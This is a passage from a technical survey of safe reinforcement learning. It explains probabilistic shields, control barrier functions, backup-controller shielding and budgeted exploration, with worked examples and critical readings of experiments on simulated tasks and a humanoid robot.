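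For an environment with unknown probabilities, the method first samples every action in every state many times in a simulator and computes PAC intervals for the probabilities. The soundness result then holds for the sampled environment with the stated confidence. The guarantee on reward is much weaker. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a safe policy beats the limit by 5 percentage points. To guarantee a return that falls short of the best by no more than 4% of the largest return the reward limits permit, the probabilities must be accurate to about one in a million, which would take on the order of a trillion samples of each action in each state.

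Sampling also can't prove that a transition is impossible. The designer must therefore supply either the graph of the environment, which lists the possible transitions, or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a minimum probability of 1% and an overall confidence of 95%, in a grid of 225 cells with five actions, an action must have the same result in about 1,600 trials before the method can rule out any other. Testing every action in every cell would take 1.8 million trials, some of them dangerous outside a simulator.

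Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with three random seeds and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. One rule required an agent that touched a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step, with a probability of at least 99%. The robust shields stayed within the limits in every environment. With few or a moderate number of samples, a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limits, although it often earned more reward. With many samples, the robust shields earned nearly as much reward as a shield that knew the true probabilities. With very few, the probability intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

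However, the limits were loose, and in four of the six environments they allowed the agent to break the rule in up to half of all episodes. Each safety measurement also used only 15 episodes, too few to distinguish a 95% success rate from 99%. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the experiments, as long as the simulator matches the real environment.

### Adaptive shielding

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) considers an agent that has no such simulator and must collect its data by acting in the environment, where accidents have consequences. The designer supplies the graph and the unsafe states. After every 1,000 episodes, the software updates its intervals and builds a new shield from them. By default, the shield is robust and allows actions with a risk of up to 5% over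 the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

A robust shield blocks actions known to be dangerous, but it also blocks actions the agent has rarely tried. If the agent never tries an action, the interval never narrows and the shield never changes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore by picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When they restricted the random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

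An optimistic shield also encourages exploration, because it allows an action until the data show that it is dangerous. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, robust shields did not lead to safer final policies than optimistic ones. The agent found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The robust shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were more uncertain.

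The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many accidents during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The largest difference from an unshielded agent came in a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield. But the adaptive shield also reduced the average reward from 30.35 to 8.27, while the agent whose shield knew the true probabilities averaged 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%.

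The horizon had a large effect in the same task:

| Horizon in steps | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With lookahead horizons of up to 75 steps, it learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. Most of the danger presumably lies near the far end of the road, because if it were spread evenly, the risk over about ten steps would have exceeded the 5% limit.

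The 5% limit is not a guarantee for whole episodes. In the aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the final policy, and updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised this to 12.9%. The default intervals also have no PAC guarantee, because they come from a faster method that needs less data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested PAC intervals, but their printed formula for the width lacks the square root that Galesloot and colleagues include. With 1,000 observations and a 0.01% allowed chance of error for each interval, the printed formula gives a margin of 0.5 percentage points instead of 7, so if the software used this formula, the PAC intervals were far too narrow.

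| | Robust shielding | Adaptive shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | States, the labels the rule refers to, and either the graph or a minimum probability | States, which of them are unsafe, and the graph |
| Source of data | A simulator that can try any action in any state | The agent's own episodes |
| Limit applies to | The whole episode | The next steps from each state |
| Guarantee | The limit holds with a stated confidence | None for the whole episode |
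| Blocked actions during learning | Never taken | Taken during random exploration |

Both methods also assume that the agent can identify its state, at least as far as safety is concerned, and that the probabilities do not change. The graph may be the hardest item to get right. If a walkway can collapse but the graph omits that transition, every model the shield considers assigns a collapse zero probability. Supplying a minimum probability instead avoids this only if the minimum is correct. With a minimum of 1%, a walkway that collapses once in 10,000 crossings would probably not collapse in any of the 1,600 trials.

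## Barrier functions as limits on exploration, and a humanoid robot trained with one

A shield like the water tank's needs a finite list of states, and the list grows quickly when a designer divides a continuous space into cells. Control engineers usually describe the permitted states of a moving machine with a formula instead. They choose a safety function h of the state that is zero or positive where the machine may be and negative where it must not be, such as inside a wall. The value of h falls steadily as the machine approaches danger, so a filter can slow the machine well before it reaches the boundary.

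### The decrease rule

An agent obeys the barrier rule if, at every step,

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t),

where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of h may rise freely, but it may shrink by at most the fraction η per step. If the agent starts with h(x_0) ≥ 0, it can never reach a state where h is negative:

h(x_t) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_{t−1}) ≥ … ≥ (1 − η)^t h(x_0)
 ≥ 0.

The proof works only if the agent can always satisfy the inequality. A function h is a valid barrier function if, in every state where h ≥ 0, at least one available action satisfies it.

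Suppose a robot sets its own speed and drives straight at a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. With steps of 0.1 seconds and η = 0.1, it may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step. Its speed in metres per second therefore cannot exceed its distance in metres, so at 0.2 metres from the wall it may drive no faster than 0.2 m/s. If it starts 1 metre away and always drives at the limit, it is 35 centimetres away after one second and 12 centimetres after two, and it never touches the wall.

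The designer chooses how cautious the robot is by setting η. With η = 0.5, it could approach the wall at 5 m/s from 1 metre away. With η = 1, it could approach at 10 m/s and reach the wall in a single step, because the rule then requires only that h is not negative at the next step. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer applies the same test to its safety signal.

With η = 0, h may never fall, so the robot could never move closer to the wall. A Lyapunov function restricts a system in the same way, because its value must not rise and every level therefore acts as a boundary. In their overview *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call this overly restrictive when the aim is only to stay inside a set. A barrier function has one boundary, at h = 0, and the robot can move back and forth inside it. But unlike Perkins and Barto's steadily falling Lyapunov function, a barrier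 function does not guarantee progress, so a robot that stands still forever satisfies the wall rule.

Unlike the Lyapunov condition of Chow and colleagues, which limits only an average, the barrier rule applies to every step of every episode.

The rule also helps when the robot is already outside the safe set. If someone pushes the robot 10 centimetres past a safety line, h is −0.1, and the rule requires at least −0.09 at the next step. The robot must undo at least a tenth of the remaining breach in each step. This may be too slow if the wall is just behind the line. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) proposes a constraint with two boundaries. If a disturbance pushes the machine over the outer boundary, the constraint still prevents it from crossing the inner one.

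### When the robot controls its acceleration

Motors produce forces, so most robots control their acceleration and can't change speed instantly. Distance alone is then not a valid barrier function, because the robot, like the braking car, may be unable to stop in time even while h is positive. For example, a robot that can slow down by 2 m/s each second needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 m/s.

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) explains the difficulty with the gap between two cars. The rate at which the gap changes depends on the cars' speeds, and the driver's acceleration does not appear in it. A rule about that rate therefore gives the driver nothing to choose. The usual remedy is to build a second function that includes the speed. Write d for the distance to the wall and v for the speed towards it. In the example with direct speed control, the rule limited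 v to d. The new function turns this limit on the action into a limit on the state:

h₂ = d − τv, with τ = 1 second.

The filter now applies the decrease rule to h₂. At 1 metre and 0.8 m/s, h₂ is 0.2 and may fall no lower than 0.18 in the next step. The robot moves about 0.08 metres closer in that time, so it must slow to 0.74 m/s by braking at 0.6 m/s². Ames and colleagues describe a barrier function of this form for adaptive cruise control, where τ is the minimum time gap to the car in front.

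The guarantee now covers fewer states. As Moon and colleagues stress, the filter keeps the robot in states where both the distance and the new function are non-negative, so the safe distance depends on the robot's speed. A robot 1 metre away and moving at 1.5 m/s is outside this set, although its brakes could stop it in 0.56 metres.

The new function also fails if the brakes are too weak. To keep v at or below d when the two are equal, the robot must brake at a rate numerically equal to its speed, so brakes of 2 m/s² are enough only up to 2 m/s. At 3 m/s and 3 metres away, the robot has no action that satisfies the rule, even though it could stop in 2.25 metres. Moon and colleagues' wall example avoids this problem by assuming unlimited acceleration.

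For the wall, a better choice is d − v²/4, the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on. Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing such functions. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and sets h to the smallest safety margin that would occur during the manoeuvre if it began from the current state. The manoeuvre then always satisfies the rule. For the wall this gives a short formula, but for most machines the designer has to simulate the manoeuvre from each state and estimate how the result changes with every variable. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes hard to compute as the number of variables grows.

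A designer can also search for h among polynomials of a fixed degree. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes finding a suitable barrier function as NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Checking an action against a given h takes one inequality, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding a valid h.

### A barrier filter with learned dynamics

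A filter also needs a model that predicts the next state. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, let this model be poor at first. They assume that the machine moves according to

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(x_t) a_t + u(x_t),

where the designer supplies f and g, and u is everything the designer's model leaves out. The agent estimates u from its own experience with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a margin of error for each prediction. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier rule even at the unfavourable end of that margin.

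Suppose the robot that sets its own speed needs a margin of 3 centimetres per step to cover possible error. At 0.5 metres, the rule allows the robot to move 5 centimetres closer. The filter subtracts the margin and allows 2 centimetres, or 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5. At 0.3 metres, the margin equals the whole allowance, so the robot must stop approaching. The margin shrinks as the robot gathers data, and the robot can then go closer.

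If no action within the motors' limits satisfies the rule, the filter picks the one that falls short of it by the least. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the shortfall is never more than ε, the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1, a shortfall of 1 centimetre per step could take the robot at most 10 centimetres past its boundary.

They state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where a margin of two standard deviations corresponds to 95% confidence. If that confidence applies to each prediction separately, the chance that every prediction error in a long episode stays within its margin is below 95%. An error larger than the margin would do harm only near the boundary, so the effect may be small.

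Cheng and colleagues also wanted the filter to help the agent learn. Suppose the policy proposes 1 m/s at 0.2 metres from the wall and the filter corrects this to 0.2 m/s. An ordinary learner would adjust its policy around the proposed 1 m/s, which the robot never carried out. In their method, the next policy adds the old correction of −0.8 m/s to its own output, so learning continues from the speed the robot used. To apply every past correction exactly, the agent would have to store every earlier policy, so a second neural network learns to imitate the sum of the corrections. Errors in that network do not affect safety, because the filter still checks the final action, but they undermine a separate proof that performance can drop only by a limited amount from one update to the next.

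Cheng and colleagues added the filter to two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and compared each with its unfiltered version in two simulations. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57°) of upright. The designer's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The filtered agents never left the permitted range and quickly came close to the best possible performance. The unfiltered agents went far outside the range during training and only sometimes found a comparable policy. At first the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range, but by the end of training it made no corrections.

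In the second simulation, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in heavy traffic and had to save fuel. The barrier function required a gap of 2 metres. The agent's model ignored friction and described the other drivers inaccurately, and each car's acceleration included random noise. Neither filtered agent broke the limit. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. Filtered TRPO learned faster and performed better than plain TRPO. Filtered DDPG never found a good policy, but it was just as safe, because the filter does not depend on how well the agent learns.

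Both tasks had powerful actuators, which make a valid barrier function much easier to find. The pendulum's motor could exert more than three times the torque of gravity at the edge of the permitted range. Cheng and colleagues let the simulated cars accelerate or brake at up to 100 m/s², roughly ten times what a road car can do. They acknowledge that they assume a valid h and that computing one is difficult. They use only linear functions of the state for h, which can represent the gap between cars but not the distance to a round obstacle. They write that the method could support more general functions.

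In *Safe Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Control Barrier Functions*, Cohen and Belta (2021) have the agent explore unfamiliar states in a model that it learns as it goes, rather than on the real system. A barrier-based controller protects the real system whether or not learning succeeds, but the designer must still supply the barrier function.

### Learning the barrier function itself

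Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, train a neural network to serve as h. The designer supplies the unsafe states and a starting policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. The network's output must meet three requirements:

- It is non-negative at the starting state.
- It is negative at every unsafe state.
- From any state where it is non-negative, the current policy leads only to states where it is still non-negative.

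Luo and Ma build the first two requirements into the formula for h. For the third, they search for the state where the policy would bring h lowest at the next step, and train h to remove any violation there. The search uses the worst prediction from several learned models of the dynamics. The agent then explores inside the certified region, improves its models with the new data, and trains a better policy and an h that certifies a larger region.

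Luo and Ma tested this on four small tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, three of which rewarded the agent for going close to the safety limit. Their agent had no unsafe episodes in four runs of each task. The four other methods had many unsafe episodes, at least 80 even on a simple pendulum task. One of them, SAC, earned more reward than their agent on the two cart tasks.

The result depends on the models' range of predictions being wide enough to include the true outcome, and Luo and Ma say that they only approximate this. The tasks also had just two to four state variables, while a humanoid robot has dozens. With more variables, the agent would need far more data to predict long sequences of movements accurately.

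### CBF-RL: a filter during training only

In *CBF-RL* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Werner and colleagues make the problem manageable for a humanoid by defining h for a much simpler model of the robot. For obstacle avoidance, for example, the model treats the robot as a disc on the floor that can set its own velocity, like the robot in the first wall example. They use the barrier function only while the robot trains in simulation, so the real robot runs on its learned policy alone.

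The filter lets h fall at a rate of at most αh per second. In a simulator with time steps of Δt, this is nearly the same as the rule above with η = αΔt, and Yang and colleagues prove that the difference vanishes as the steps get shorter. They recommend steps of at most about 0.01 seconds. Like Dalal and colleagues' layer, the filter uses a closed-form formula to correct velocities, which keeps computation fast when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel.

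Training with a filter alone would give the policy little reason to propose safe actions, since the filter corrects the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues therefore add a barrier term to the reward:

r = min(s, 0) + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here s is the margin by which the proposed velocity satisfies the barrier rule, with a negative value if it breaks the rule, and v_safe is the filter's corrected velocity. If the policy proposes 1 m/s at 0.2 metres from the wall and α is 1 per second, the filter allows 0.2 m/s. The first part is then −0.8. With σ = 0.5, the rest is about −0.92, so the total is about −1.72. The total is zero if the proposed velocity needs no correction.

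They first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. They trained four versions of the policy and ran each through more than 1,000 random layouts. The table gives each version's success rate.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
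| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues found the same with shielded agents in the game Snake.

Once the filter is off, the barrier reward accounts for nearly all the benefit. Adding the filter to training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 layouts. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% with the filter and 87.6% without it. The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning. Only the faster learning has practical value here, because simulated crashes cause no damage.

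The size of the barrier reward may explain much of its success. In this task Yang and colleagues multiplied it by 100, so the proposal in the example above would reduce the robot's reward by 172 points in a single step. The robot could earn at most 20 points per step for moving towards its goal, and it lost only 1 point for a collision. The barrier term also takes effect before the robot hits anything, unlike a penalty for crashing.

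The proof about short time steps does not quite cover this test either, because it requires a smooth barrier function. Here h is the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle, which is not smooth where two of them are equally close. The filter accounts for only the nearest one, just as Dalal and colleagues' layer accounts for only the most pressing constraint.

### Obstacles and stairs with the Unitree G1

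Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in 4,096 parallel simulations. Each policy runs 50 times a second and sets target positions for the 12 lower-body joints. The team wrote one barrier function for each of two tasks.

For obstacle avoidance, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as circles. On the real robot, a camera located the obstacles. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into them, it changed its velocity to avoid them.

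On stairs, a common failure is catching a toe on the next step. Here h is the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the front of the stair after the one the robot is stepping onto. The robot climbed without seeing the stairs, judging their height and depth from its own joints and movements. It climbed wooden stairs 14 centimetres high, concrete stairs outdoors and an indoor flight with steps 30 centimetres high, where the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the barrier changes.

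These trials show that a policy can carry barrier-like behaviour from simulation to a real humanoid, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials or the failure rate on the real robot. The stair policy's training also included a new reward for lifting the feet to suit the stair ahead and a penalty on the force at the moving foot. If the comparison policy lacked these too, the barrier function may explain only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues give the barrier rewards for the humanoid training in full, but they don't explain how the filter converts a corrected body velocity into joint positions.

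### What the robot loses without its filter

A running filter checks every action before the robot carries it out. If h is valid and the model is correct, the safety proof holds for any policy, including an untrained one. Without the filter, the evidence for safety is how the policy behaved in tests. In the navigation test, removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

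Even with a filter, the humanoid would not have had a full safety guarantee, because the barrier function models the robot as a disc that can stop instantly. A walking robot has momentum and may have to finish its stride before stopping. A filter would still catch some of the policy's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for removing the filter. Solving an optimisation problem at every step takes computing power that a humanoid may not have to spare, and noisy sensors make a filter unreliable. The first reason is weak when there is only one constraint, because their own formula then gives the solution in a few operations. The second is stronger, since a policy can learn from noisy training data to keep a wider margin. But the robot's policy uses the same camera to locate obstacles, so sensor noise still affects it without the filter.

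Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, go further in the same direction. They object that a policy cannot learn from the consequences of its own actions if the filter always corrects them, and that Yang and colleagues tested only stationary obstacles. In *DODGER*'s simulated training, the robot carries out the policy's own actions, and the filter's output only guides learning. The barrier function accounts for how fast each obstacle is moving relative to the robot. The resulting policy steered a real G1 around moving pedestrians without a filter. This kind of training gives up safe exploration entirely, so it is suitable only in simulation.

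Other researchers keep the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found in simulations and on a real drone that a policy performs better with a filter if it was trained with one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) gives existing humanoid controllers extra training for the same purpose.

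*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a permanent filter need not lower the best performance an agent can reach. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply this result to a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action would make harm unavoidable. The wall rule with η = 0.1 is stricter. It forbids the first robot from approaching at 2 m/s from 1 metre away, even though that robot could stop at the next step. If speed near the wall earned reward, the rule would permanently reduce the reward the robot could earn.

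Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the worst harm that will follow each action, and a second network acts as a filter, using these estimates to correct the policy. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk while keeping its whole body away from a protected area, the filtered policy had a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% of the reward of an unfiltered one. If every action leads to some harm, the filter chooses the one with the least. After a hard push, for instance, the robot falls away from the person beside it instead of trying to keep its balance. The method needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a handwritten barrier function, but Zhang and colleagues describe the learned values as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate.

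## Exploring with a trusted controller in reserve

A valid barrier function is hard to find for a complicated machine, but engineers often have a controller that already works, such as one that brakes a car, one that makes a drone hover, or an old policy that has run for months without an accident. Several methods use such a controller as their main source of knowledge about safety. The learner may act freely as long as the controller could still take over and keep the system safe, so the software needs a way to check this.

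### Certifying a region around a working policy

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a policy that keeps the system stable near a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The designer also supplies an approximate model of the dynamics, limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can vary between nearby states, and a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. As in Perkins and Barto's method, v must fall at every step, not just on average.

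The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set, like the part of a valley below a certain height. If the policy lowers v at every state in the set except the goal, the system can never leave the set and eventually settles at the goal. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

To check this condition, the software has to predict v one step ahead with an imperfect model. A Gaussian process, the statistical method that Cheng and colleagues used with their barrier filter, learns the model's errors and gives a margin for each prediction. There are infinitely many states, so the software checks a grid of them and adds a margin for the states in between. A grid state x passes if

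(highest plausible v at the next step) < v(x) − Kτ,

where τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid state, and K depends on the limits the designer supplied. Suppose v is 4 at some grid state and the model predicts 3.5 at the next step, give or take 0.3. The highest plausible value is 3.8. With K = 5 and τ = 0.02, it has to be below 3.9, so the state passes. On a coarser grid with τ = 0.05, it has to be below 3.75, so the state fails even if the policy is perfectly stable there. The certified region is the largest level set in which every grid state passes.

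Inside this region, the agent may try actions that its policy would not choose, as long as even the worst plausible next state is still inside. If c is 5 and v is 4, the agent may take an action that could raise v to 4.9, but not one that could raise it to 5.1. The agent picks the permitted experiment whose effect on v is most uncertain, and afterwards the policy brings the system back towards the goal. Each measurement narrows the margins, so more grid states pass and c can rise.

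Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the certified region always lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the system out of it. They also prove that an idealised version of the algorithm eventually explores as far as a learner that starts from the same region and knows almost exactly how each action there changes v. This version has to solve an optimisation problem they call intractable. Their practical version improves the policy first and then computes the region for it, so it loses the exploration guarantee. If an update makes the region smaller, the agent can go back to the previous policy.

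They tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The supplied model understated the mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true stable region. The neural-network policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. However, the software used margins of two standard deviations for each state separately, which are narrower than the proof requires.

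A pendulum has two state variables, angle and speed. With 100 grid values for each, the software has up to 10,000 states to check. A cart balancing a pole has four variables and would need 100 million states, and a drone with twelve would need 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed. They also point out that the check does not have to run in real time, because the agent can safely use its last certified policy until the check finishes.

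The theory also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region to take a measurement there. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that this amounts to having a simulator that can start anywhere, and concludes that the method does not suit ordinary online learning.

### Model predictive shielding

Certifying a whole region takes a lot of computation for states the system may never visit. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed checking only the situation the agent is in. The method assumes that the designer knows the dynamics exactly and that they involve no chance. At each step, the shield does the following:

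1. It simulates the learner's proposed action to find the next state.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. It allows the action if the backup reaches a region where it can stay safe for ever, without passing through a forbidden state on the way. Otherwise it carries out the backup's action.

The car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. It is 42.5 metres away, and the learner proposes to hold this speed for 0.1 seconds. That would leave 40.5 metres, so the shield allows it. If the learner proposes the same again, the shield brakes instead, because only 38.5 metres would be left. The learner regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the test, so the car does not have to come to a halt.

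The car starts in a state from which the backup works. The shield allows an action only after confirming that the backup also works from the next state. If the shield blocks an action, the car follows a path that an earlier simulation showed to be safe. The backup therefore always remains available. Each check takes at most N simulated steps of the backup, however many variables the state has, and can account for obstacles that the sensors have just detected.

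A parked car stays safe without control, but a pole balanced upright on a cart falls at the slightest disturbance. For such systems, Bastani adds a simple balancing controller and certifies that it keeps the pole safe within a level set of a Lyapunov function around the upright position. This region can be small because a separate recovery policy brings the system back to it. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning and needs no safety proof, since the shield simulates each recovery before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield block more actions but does not make it unsafe.

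Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. Without a shield, the learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on, but almost none of the states it visited in runs of 1,000 steps were safe. With the shield, every state was safe at both lengths, but the cart did not travel as far. The certificate for the balancing controller used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the proof did not strictly apply to the cart.

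### Backups that get in the way

A backup that only brakes can leave the agent stuck. Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap in a rotating wall. Each time it approaches, the shield predicts a collision and pushes it back, so the agent never gathers experience beyond the gap.

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) respond by planning a better recovery. When the shield blocks an action, a planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that stays within the states from which the backup works. It adds the learner's estimate of future reward to account for what happens after the fifth step. If it finds no plan, the original backup takes over. The learner receives a large penalty for the blocked action and learns from the action the planner chose instead.

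They compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which had moving obstacles. Averaged over those eight, the original shield intervened about 90 times per episode at the end of training and the dynamic version about 21 times. The dynamic version also raised the average return from 7.3 to 11.9. In the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls and a robot that controls its acceleration, it raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0. In some tasks the original shield intervened more often as training went on, because the learner headed more directly for the goal and met the obstacles more often. Of the five tasks without moving obstacles, the dynamic version earned far more on two and the original slightly more on one, and they tied on the other two.

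Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which is too slow for many robots, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. With γ = 0.99 and n = 5, this factor is 0.95, so the theorem explains little of the improvement, and the learner's estimates of future reward are probably more important.

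In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to when the shield tests the backup. Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup would work after one more step of the main controller. An alternative, gatekeeper, checks many possible times for switching to the backup and lets the main controller continue if any of them works. Every action that model predictive shielding allows also passes this test.

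In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot moves along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drives the robot into a side pocket. When the robot is near its goal, continuing for 0.1 seconds and then turning back might lead to a collision, but continuing for six seconds would bring it safely to the goal. The original shield sends it back to the pocket each time, but gatekeeper lets it continue. Kim and colleagues also tested a barrier function built from the backup manoeuvre, the construction that Ames and colleagues describe.

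| Method | Hallway: steps left to the main controller | Reached the goal | Highway: steps left to the main controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function from the backup | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

On the highway the car's own lane was clear, so every lane change the other two methods forced was unnecessary. The results are averages over only five trials, and the main controllers were hand-written. In the hallway, gatekeeper predicted the motion ten seconds ahead, which would be harder with a learner that changes its policy after every episode.

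### Shielding with learned dynamics

In all these tests, the shield had an accurate model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances, using repeated simulations to estimate the chance of recovery. A strict limit on risk requires many simulations. To show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below one in 100,000, the shield would need about 300,000 simulated recoveries without a failure, and would have to run as many again at the next step.

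Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, calculate the uncertainty instead of sampling it and learn the dynamics during training. For each future step, their shield computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. It allows an action if every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies inside a region that the backup never leaves. The designer must supply the backup and this region.

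By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, over five runs of each. It did have some early in training, because the model's margins were not yet reliable. The proof covers only the period after the margins become reliable. This is a serious gap for safe exploration, because the agent knows least early in training.

### A cautious policy and a running total of cost

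Model predictive shielding forbids certain states outright. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply a similar test to a CMDP, where the agent has a safety budget d0. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a baseline policy that respects the budget but may perform poorly. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent also learns a dynamics model that estimates its own uncertainty.

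From this model the agent computes Q(x, a), a pessimistic estimate of the constraint cost still to come if it takes action a in state x and follows the baseline afterwards. The estimate adds a charge for uncertainty at every predicted step:

charge = λ × (size of the model's uncertainty at that step).

At step t, the agent may take the action its new policy proposes only if

(constraint cost so far) + γᵗ Q(x, a) < d0,

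where costs count for less the later they occur. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action.

For example, suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 5 and the agent has incurred a cost of 2. If a shortcut has a predicted future cost of 1.5 and the penalty for uncertainty is 2, the total is 5.5 and the baseline takes over. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 1, the total is 4.5 and the agent may take the shortcut. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov condition does not keep a running total of this kind, so it cannot give an agent more freedom when its early costs happen to be low.

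Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. Single episodes can still exceed it. The proof has several requirements:

- The random disturbances are Gaussian, with a known variance.
- The dynamics and costs vary smoothly, within known limits.
- The model's margins of error contain the true dynamics.
- The baseline respects the budget under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.

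The proof also needs a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and margins of two standard deviations, the formula gives a λ of about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 to the predicted cost of a step, so with a budget of 5, the agent would almost never be allowed to leave the baseline. In the experiments, λ was tunable, and the uncertainty estimate came from how much the predictions of a group of neural networks disagreed. In a test of several λ values on one task, the agent kept the cost within the limit more reliably with larger values but earned less reward.

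The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the baseline would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline when it can earn more by staying in control. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it collects the data that later permit more actions. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy approaches zero as the number of episodes grows.

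SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the baseline had trained with the wrong dynamics, such as a different pole length. In each task, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and SOOPER performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also worked when the agent saw only camera images, and when the baseline was learned from two million recorded steps.

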